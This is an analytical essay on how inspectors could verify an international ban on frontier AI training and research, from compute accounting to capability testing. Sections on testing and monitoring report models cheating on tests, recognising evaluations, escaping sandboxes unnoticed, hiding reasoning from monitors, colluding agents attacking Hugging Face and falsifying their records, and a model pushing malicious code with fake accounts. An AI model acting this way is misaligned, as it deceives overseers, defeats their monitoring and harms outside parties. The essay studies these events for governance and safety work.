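Inspectors must infer whether a site is training a model or just running one. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which a network technician can check. The site could still serve existing models but could not train large new ones. Where fast connections have to stay, inspectors could use software that recognises training from its pattern of power use, network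 traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work, and Ansari found no published rate of false alarms for detection from power use alone.

Modern training methods also make it harder to distinguish training a model from running one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training software then adjusts its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. During the attempts, the chips are running the model, so a training site may look like an ordinary chatbot service much of the time. An inspector who did not know this could easily misread the data.

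### Counting the operations

A site might declare a permitted job truthfully and do something else on the side. To catch this, inspectors would try to account for all the computing the site did, much as an auditor accounts for money. Meters can show how many hours each chip was active. Baker and colleagues then compare that total with the hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

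Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10²³ FLOP on H100s. If inspectors believe 40% is the best achievable utilisation, they will accept about 69,000 chip-hours for the run. If the operator's engineers have secretly reached 50%, the run took only about 56,000. The operator could use the remaining 14,000 or so for 2.5 × 10²² FLOP of undeclared work, which is above the threshold at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

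Small errors matter even more at a large site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation does about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, and 1% of that is 13 times the MIRI ban's limit. Meta saw the speed of its Llama 3 training run vary by 1–2% with the time of day, apparently because of the temperature. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that external measurement suits rules that tolerate a fairly wide margin of error. They designed their system to oversee thousands of chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s working for two months at 40% utilisation would do about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a violation four times MIRI's limit is close to the smallest their system is meant to catch.

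Two other methods have been proposed for checking how much computing an operator has done. Inspectors could estimate the number of operations directly from the electricity used. This is difficult because a chip's efficiency depends on its temperature, its clock speed and the kind of calculation it is doing. Chips also repeat some calculations during training because that can be quicker than fetching a stored result, so the hardware does more operations than the model requires. Alternatively, inspectors could learn the power pattern of each type of job and check whether the recorded pattern fits the operator's declaration. This would expose some efficiency tricks that the simple formula misses, but nobody knows how easily an operator could imitate a pattern.

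For a ban as strict as MIRI's, then, power meters at big sites would have to supplement permanent on-site inspectors and physical limits such as slow cables.

### Running the record again

Re-execution tests whether the declared work happened. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. An inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one on a trusted machine, applies the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. This avoids repeating the whole training run. If a fraction *p* of records is false, the chance that *k* random checks catch at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of detecting fraud that affects one record in a thousand, however large the data centre is.

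An operator might try to fabricate a training history that passes these checks. Baker and colleagues list many countermeasures, drawing on experiments published in 2023. A false history is much harder to construct if the model's initial weights and the order of its training data come from random numbers that the operator could not choose. A model also performs slightly better on its most recent training data than on the rest, so inspectors can test whether each checkpoint shows this pattern for the data reported just before it. They can also check that performance improves with scale at about the usual rate.

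They can also require the training code to have a standard structure. In ordinary training, each step changes the weights according to a rule of this form:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ stands for the weights at step *i*, and each *g* is a gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The function *u* turns the gradients into an adjustment, and Baker and colleagues suggest that *u* should be simple enough to write in fewer than 10,000 characters of code. Requiring this form makes it hard to pass off weights from elsewhere as the product of the declared run.

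These defences have had only limited experimental testing, and Baker and colleagues admit that someone may invent a forgery they have not thought of. Reinforcement learning also causes problems, because a model that generates its own data during training cannot receive that data in a random order fixed in advance. Even an honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because two chips can round numbers slightly differently, but in the training experiments published so far these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

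### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-execution needs a place where inspectors can run secret code without being able to take it away. Baker and colleagues call this a trusted cluster. The inspectors supply, guard and operate the machines, so they can trust the results. The inspected side controls everything that leaves the building. It supervises the operators, searches people for storage devices on their way out, limits the outgoing data and may enclose the room in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Only a short answer needs to come out, such as whether the declaration was true.

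Human auditors could leak secrets because they remember what they have seen. Baker and colleagues mention a drastic solution, which is to have volunteer auditors work in physical isolation. The idea comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford. Software with fixed tests would carry less risk of leaks, but someone would have to plan every test in advance. AI auditors could design new tests as they went and have their memories wiped afterwards. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when such agents would be reliable enough.

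Inspectors would like to use the same type of chip as the operator, but a chip from a hostile supplier might contain a hidden flaw. They could ask the operator to convert its code to run on chips they trust, or keep a small replica of one part of the operator's cluster. Imitating the operator's chip in software would be safest, but one of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would be around 10,000 times slower. Building and running this kind of facility takes experts in physical security, hardware and cryptography, but it doesn't require anyone to have designed a better model than the one under inspection.

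### Fingerprinting the traffic

The records that inspectors re-execute are useful only if the operator cannot change them later. The Oxford report proposed a "digital perimeter" that would create an unalterable record of all traffic crossing a cluster's boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) gives a detailed design for a device that could do this.

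All data moving between the cluster and the outside world passes through the device. For each batch of data, the device computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data and that nobody can reverse to recover the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data. Months later, an inspector can pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a trusted cluster, which runs the job again. If the new hash matches the old one, the original job must have been the declared one.

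Each side also has to be sure that the other is not using the device to send secret messages. The device therefore uses jointly generated random numbers to overwrite the parts of each data packet that a sender could choose freely. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible. Glass splitters in the optical fibre give both sides a copy of the relevant signals. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built, which matters because no known inspection technique can rule out deliberate flaws in a chip made by a capable adversary.

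Nobody has built the device yet, and the only speed that Cankaya and colleagues report for their own work comes from a simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a busy site with 100,000 chips might send out 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, about 8,000 times as much. This gap seems possible to close, since other engineers have built similar traffic-cleaning equipment for links of 100 gigabits per second, and a site could use several devices. Storage also seems affordable, since hard drives for a year's outgoing data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

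The biggest remaining leak is through models' answers. Rerunning a model does not always reproduce its answer exactly, so inspectors have to tolerate some differences, and an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to make the answers exactly repeatable. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that does this for one of its frontier models, reportedly with little loss of speed. Inspectors could use that software without having trained the model.

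Even a perfect device would monitor only the data centre's boundary, so a violator could still do forbidden work inside and try to use the results there. Inspectors would also need the accounting methods or taps between the chips.

### What is ready and what needs research

Interviews, whistleblower programmes, intelligence work and site visits could begin almost at once. Among the 20 hardware mechanisms Ansari rated, cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring are usable now, but counting operations inside the chip is not. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips carry the feature. A programme that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

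Chips have enough room for security features. One design would scatter 10,000 tiny security blocks across an H100 and still take up less than 1% of its area. But it takes time to make the feature withstand attacks by a government's engineers, and then for old chips to wear out. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They expect two to five years of development, then one or two years to retrofit chips that inspectors already track. Overall, Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and that they may arrive only after chip production has spread to more countries and become harder to control.

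Very little money had gone into the problem when Baker and colleagues wrote. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, which would have bought fewer than 140 H100s, and between $2 million and $10 million more expected in 2025. They say computer security experience will be especially useful for this research, but many of the security experts they interviewed found the task unfamiliar. Security engineers can normally trust somebody, such as the chip designer or the cloud company, but here they might all be working together for a government. Frontier labs do not routinely face that problem either, so a global lab would not automatically produce people who can solve it.

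### Where experience of training matters

The estimate of best achievable utilisation is the clearest case. Baker and colleagues presume that AI labs have substantial expertise in it, because getting more work from each chip saves them money. Inspectors without that expertise could assume 100% utilisation, so that no operator could hide chip-hours by being more efficient than expected. But an honest operator who achieved 50%, a common figure for training, would then be unable to account for half of its chip-hours. Better knowledge of training would therefore mainly protect honest operators from false accusations.

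Some of that knowledge comes only with scale. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. At the same failure rate per chip, a 16-chip test cluster would be interrupted about once every four months. Someone who had worked only on the small cluster would have little basis for judging whether a gap in a large run's records was suspicious. They could look up Meta's published figures, but companies publish much less about their newest systems, so inspectors would need the logs of those runs or colleagues who had worked on them.

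The same is true of recognising a false training record. Checks that compare a model's performance with its scale work only if the inspector knows the usual relationship for that kind of model, and Baker and colleagues say establishing it would take wider experiments. Many of these could use small models. A verification-only lab could train thousands of them, falsify some of the training records, and see which checks detect the false ones. It is uncertain how well the results would apply to a frontier run, especially one that relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

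Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would know what lawful training looks like, because anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to show them all the code and data beforehand and hand over checkpoints on request. Deciding whether the code contains a forbidden new method is a separate, harder task. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but allows supervised exemptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, so inspectors would see every lawful run near or above that limit. If companies instead kept racing at a slower pace, the inspectors' job would be harder, because the best achievable utilisation and the normal appearance of a run would keep changing. Inspectors would then need regular access to current runs, but they could get it by sitting beside the companies' engineers.

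The draft also requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and checking that a chip is off takes no knowledge of machine learning. If governments were willing to enforce the shutdown, gaps in the inspectors' expertise at declared sites would therefore lead to the loss of some useful computing. Inspectors cannot use this fallback at a covert site until somebody finds it.

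## Can people who do not build frontier models judge whether one is dangerous?

People who have never trained a frontier model can show that one is dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests developers' models, did so repeatedly in 2026. Nobody, including the companies that build the models, can yet reliably show that one is safe. When outsiders learned less than developers, it was mostly because they lacked records, time or permission to publish. A global lab would help most with the few questions that require training a model again.

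All this matters whenever a ban depends on what a model can do, as it would under the CIGI tiers.

### From a feared harm to a score

A dangerous-capability test starts from a specific harm, such as a model breaking into a company's network without human help. Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they build tasks that stand in for the harm. They switch off the safeguards that make the public version refuse, give the model tools such as a command line, and limit how much text it may produce. They run the model several times, score the runs and compare the results with a threshold chosen in advance.

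A common stand-in for cyberattacks is a cyber range, which UK AISI describes as a simulated network with weaknesses that an attacker must exploit one after another. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI. It completed 22 steps on average, and testers could measure its progress even in the attempts it failed.

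Designing a cyber range takes people who know how attackers get into networks, and a test for help with biological weapons would need biologists. Neither job requires experience training models. Testers also have to check how a model got its score, because models sometimes cheat. UK AISI built an automated monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the number of detected cases as a minimum. In one test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

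### Why elicitation decides the result

A model's score depends partly on how the testers set up the test. In the April tests, performance kept improving as the testers let the model write more, up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words). That was the highest limit they tried, so they don't know how well it would have done with more.

Test results also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how much this setup affected one consultancy's results. One model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model that the developer had tuned for cyber work carried out the same task. Someone who tested only the first model might have taken its refusal for a lack of ability.

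Developers have an advantage in testing their own models. They can train a model further for the test, they know what data it was trained on, and they have spent months learning which setups get the best performance from it. Outsiders who can use only the public version will find that it refuses some of their requests. But a developer can remove most of this disadvantage by giving them a version without safeguards, its best software and a generous budget. Outsiders may also need to train the model further, which takes machine-learning skill and access to the weights, but usually far less compute than building the model did. A good testing body therefore needs some people who can train models, but it does not need to train frontier models from scratch.

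### What a string of failures proves

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (November 2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argued that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or tool.

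Even with the setup fixed, failures leave more room for danger than one might expect. Suppose a model succeeds in each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with those failures, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all 10 runs of a test, its true success rate could be as high as 26%. After 100 failures with no successes, it could still be about 3%. At that rate, someone who ran the model another 100 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success, which might be enough to cause the harm. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs, all of them failures. At $168 a run, a typical cost in a recent cyber test, testing one scenario with one setup would cost about $500,000. Governments can afford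 this, but the result would not apply to setups the testers did not try.

A newer version of a model can also overturn a negative result. At first, no model could solve Cooling Tower, a UK AISI range that simulates an industrial control system. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview then solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That checkpoint also solved The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier checkpoint had.

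Barnett and Thiergart accepted that tests can provide some evidence against certain risks of misuse if the testers put in enough effort. If skilled testers with a large budget cannot get a model to help with an attack, an amateur probably can't either. This reasoning is much weaker for a government, which may have better experts than the testers. But Barnett and Thiergart thought that tests could not robustly assess risks from AI systems acting on their own.

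Two years later, their main point still holds, including for developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. A capability ban therefore needs a rule for cases where tests find no dangerous abilities. No amount of testing will supply proof of safety if regulators demand it, but requiring proof of danger will let some dangerous models through. This is one reason to limit training compute instead of capabilities.

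### The range that fell at the first attempt

After April, the institute built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one had none. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

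| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. The institute also saw the models behave in new ways, forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. The result does not show that the models would beat an alert security team, because nobody was defending the network during the attacks. It is also limited by a setup error that gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended.

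OpenAI had reached a similar judgement on its own. Under its rules, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. After preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level, and it later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch. UK AISI, which did not build either model, said its results supported the rating for both.

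Other outsiders found clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but solved none in the top "Elite" category. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the testers' difficulty ratings did not quite match its performance. A regulator who read only the Elite result might have rated the model much lower than a regulator who read only the British report.

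UK AISI's main constraint was the time it takes to build a good test. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once models solve a range every time, testers can no longer use it to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, so the institute will need a harder range. A global lab might warn its testers earlier because it would see its own models improve during training. But developers' tests also become too easy, and a company can give outsiders the same warning by letting them test early versions of its models.

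### Models that recognise a test

A model might be able to do great harm but never attempt it, so testers examine its behaviour as well as its abilities. They put it in a situation where misbehaving would help it and watch what it does. The result means little if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

Newer models increasingly detect safety tests and may give the answers evaluators want to see, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). At that rate, only four of every 100 cases would show how the model acts when it does not consider that possibility, which is too few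 to learn much from.

A model could also fail an ability test on purpose. The formula for failures assumes that test runs are a fair sample of later use, which would not be true for such a model. Testers who did hundreds of extra runs would then become more confident but learn no more about what the model can do.

More realistic tests help because a model can recognise a test from inconsistent data or odd replies from tools. Developers have an advantage because they hold records of how customers use their models. An outside body would need those records, or permission to observe the model in use, more than it would need a model of its own. Even developers have not solved the problem. Anthropic warned in its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

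### When watching gets harder

If tests before release cannot establish that a model is safe, regulators have to rely more on monitoring it in use. Usually a second AI system reads the model's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews and other evidence to assess how this monitoring might erode. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties the monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

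凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models UK AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning misses any steps the model doesn't write down. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave certain things out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

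The institute then told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, from a developer the institute did not name, reached 32%. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

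OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) approached the same problem by examining how training affects what monitors can see. It found that models which predict text better in their first stage of training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning can give models more control over what their written reasoning shows. Like the British team, OpenAI's researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder. Outsiders could detect the trend by testing finished models, but finding its causes required comparing models trained in different ways. A verification-only lab could do some of that work on small models, but it would again need developers' results to know whether its findings held for frontier models.

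### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and outsiders were able to study the failure from inside OpenAI. Two people from METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one from the research group Redwood Research worked there for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning.

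*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the attack to a cybersecurity test that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many also tried to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, some entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run. Inspectors who rely on such records would need a way to check them.

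The investigators had the skill to work this out, but the data was incomplete and there was too much of it for them to read. They had planned a single two-day visit but returned twice, once to clarify how OpenAI had put the records together and once because the records were incomplete. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", an agent's name that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project. Because of the volume of data, they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

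OpenAI also limited the inquiry by excluding earlier incidents during training and restricting how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some judgement calls in drafting. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

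Developers also struggle with the volume of records. After the July attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got into real outside systems. The search missed a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic knew how to build the models but not where to look, and its staff discovered the gap while collecting records to share with METR for an outside review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and used its own model to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

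According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to include interviews with staff, complete records, searches of training data for similar incidents, and runs of the models involved to reproduce what they did. All of this takes access and compute. METR also wants ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and train again to see whether the behaviour disappears. On a frontier model, this could mean repeating much of the training run. The developer could do it under supervision, but an inspectorate that did not trust the developer would want to do it independently, and a global lab would have the staff and chips for that.

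### Two readings of the same evidence

Developers and outsiders have seldom published separate findings on the same model. One direct comparison followed an accident in UK AISI's testing. In July 2026, the institute ran seven models 122 times in total on simulated networks with internet access. Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to push for approval, but the developer never accepted the code.

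XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI analysed the incident using different methods and agreed on what had happened. Both also found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models misbehaved far less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training might have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised a test. Anthropic knew much more about the training, but that knowledge did not settle the question, and the company had an interest in crediting its own training. Neither organisation had a method for telling a well-behaved model from one that was cautious because it recognised a test.

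In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR mostly judges the company's evidence instead of collecting its own. In May, METR (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found several weaknesses, including a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR did not accept Anthropic's argument, but it accepted the conclusion, partly because its own tests had shown that the model could not do such research in key fields.

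In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. Their reassurance therefore depended largely on what the models had failed to do, the kind of evidence Barnett and Thiergart warned about. Part of their doubt came from limited access, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. More access would have helped them judge Anthropic's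 monitoring, but it would not have provided a reliable test for hidden aims.

METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had said publicly that the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

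METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors, so readers could not check METR's conclusions for themselves. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. METR still understood the figures well enough to criticise how Anthropic had presented them.

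None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment. Nobody has given developers and outsiders the same model, budget and time and measured which group could elicit more capability from the model. Until someone does, it is hard to know how much skill in elicitation comes only from building frontier models. The experiment would be fairly cheap, and its results would bear directly on the case for a global lab.

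### Testing during a halt

A complete halt would change what testers look for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to police a research ban, including testing models for unexplained gains in ability. Inspectors could record how well each lawful model performs and ask questions if a company's next version did much better than its declared compute and methods would suggest. They would not have to prove that anything was safe, and a surprisingly good result would be informative even if the testers had missed other abilities. They would need to know how much improvement to expect, but this would get easier if lawful methods stopped changing.

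A violator could still hand over an older model, or train the new one to fail the tests. Inspectors might catch a substituted model by comparing it with the weights running on the company's chips. Deliberate failure is harder to catch, because developers and inspectors alike struggle to tell a model that fails on purpose from one that lacks the ability.

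## Can outsiders recognise forbidden research?

Outsiders can recognise much forbidden research if they can see it and the rules are clear about what is allowed. Judging whether an unfamiliar method will matter is harder, and experience of frontier development would help more with this than it does with counting chips. But the most dangerous violation would be a secret project, and research skill is of little help in finding one.

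### How fast a threshold wears out

Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold over time, which is why a ban may have to cover research as well. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *g* each year. To keep out the same models after *t* years, a compute threshold *T* must fall to:

T ÷ gᵗ

With *g* = 3, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP falls to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. The largest cluster that may go unmonitored has to shrink at the same rate.

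The factor of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. Several newer estimates are higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put *g* at around 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025, and projected about 20 for the following year. The ranges are wide because companies seldom publish how much compute they used, which leaves few models to compare.

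Much of this progress may come from better training data. One technique, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Existing models would still be available to distil during a halt, so small training runs could keep catching up with them. But distillation cannot pass on abilities that the larger model lacks. The highest estimates of *g* therefore apply best to existing capabilities, and less well to the new ones that a ban on superintelligence mainly aims to prevent.

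A research ban would lower *g* by reducing the number of people looking for improvements. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once the research became a crime. If the logarithm of *g* fell in proportion, a *g* of 10 would drop to between 1.02 and 1.26. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the first 10% of effort may find more than 10% of the improvements, and a single discovery as large as the transformer would cause a jump that a smooth average doesn't capture.

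Freezing the size of training runs might also slow progress, even without a research ban. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the older type of language network that transformers replaced. They also removed newer components from the transformer to measure each one's contribution. Together, the components they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with scale, from a factor of 8 at an easy performance target to 29 at a harder one. When they extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, two changes that help mainly in large training runs accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains, measured logarithmically.

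Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used these results to estimate that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2017 and 2025, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, which makes *g* about 1.9 instead of 3.3. This evidence is suggestive but limited. It depends largely on one set of experiments, none much above 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Ho and colleagues had found little sign of such scale effects in their own data.

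The table shows how different values of *g* would affect the MIRI draft's ban. The last column assumes the same optimistic chip performance as Scher and colleagues did when they calculated that 16 H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Where it comes from | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Time 16 H100s need to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | Research effort cut to 10%, starting from *g* = 10 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 15 months |
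| 1.9 | Forethought, with training runs held at a fixed size | 2.8 × 10²³ | 200 days |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²² | 7 days |
| 20 | MIRI's expectation for catch-up | 2.5 × 10²¹ | under 2 days |

At a *g* of 10, the ban would after two years start at the level where the draft now starts only monitoring. Barnett (2026) therefore thinks, in *The Closing Window*, that governments would need some limits on research for any halt longer than a few months. Forethought thinks a hard cap on training runs makes such limits less necessary. They disagree mainly about how fast efficiency would improve if compute were frozen, which nobody has measured at the frontier.

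Forethought is also sceptical of the opposite policy of slowing research while compute keeps growing. AI 2040, a plan published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. At that scale, even a clumsy version of a good idea might beat existing methods by a margin too large to overlook.

More compute also leaves less time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the world's computing capacity doubles every six months. A secret project that starts six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months two years later. In the worked example, cooperation stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or after 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on assumed values and are not forecasts, but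 they suggest that an inspector who is competent in the first year of a pause might be too slow in the third.

### How small an experiment can be

Researchers can discover a lot with very few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing went into the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, and the MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 unmonitored. The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight older chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that many operations in under two hours. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

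The true requirements may be higher. Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale, and the closed companies' own innovations. The hardware behind a typical innovation has also been roughly doubling each year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and might turn to methods that suit small training runs.

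Small experiments are less useful for finding out which ideas matter. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other innovations show their advantage only at large scale. For some years developers followed a recipe that gave models too little training data for their size, partly because the tests behind it used small models, where it performed about as well as the recipe that later replaced it. The transformer was easier to spot, since it was already several times more efficient than the LSTM in small tests.

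A secret project with a few dozen chips could therefore produce promising ideas, perhaps including one as important as the transformer, but it would often have trouble telling which ideas were good. Testing them would require more chips, which would make the project easier to detect.

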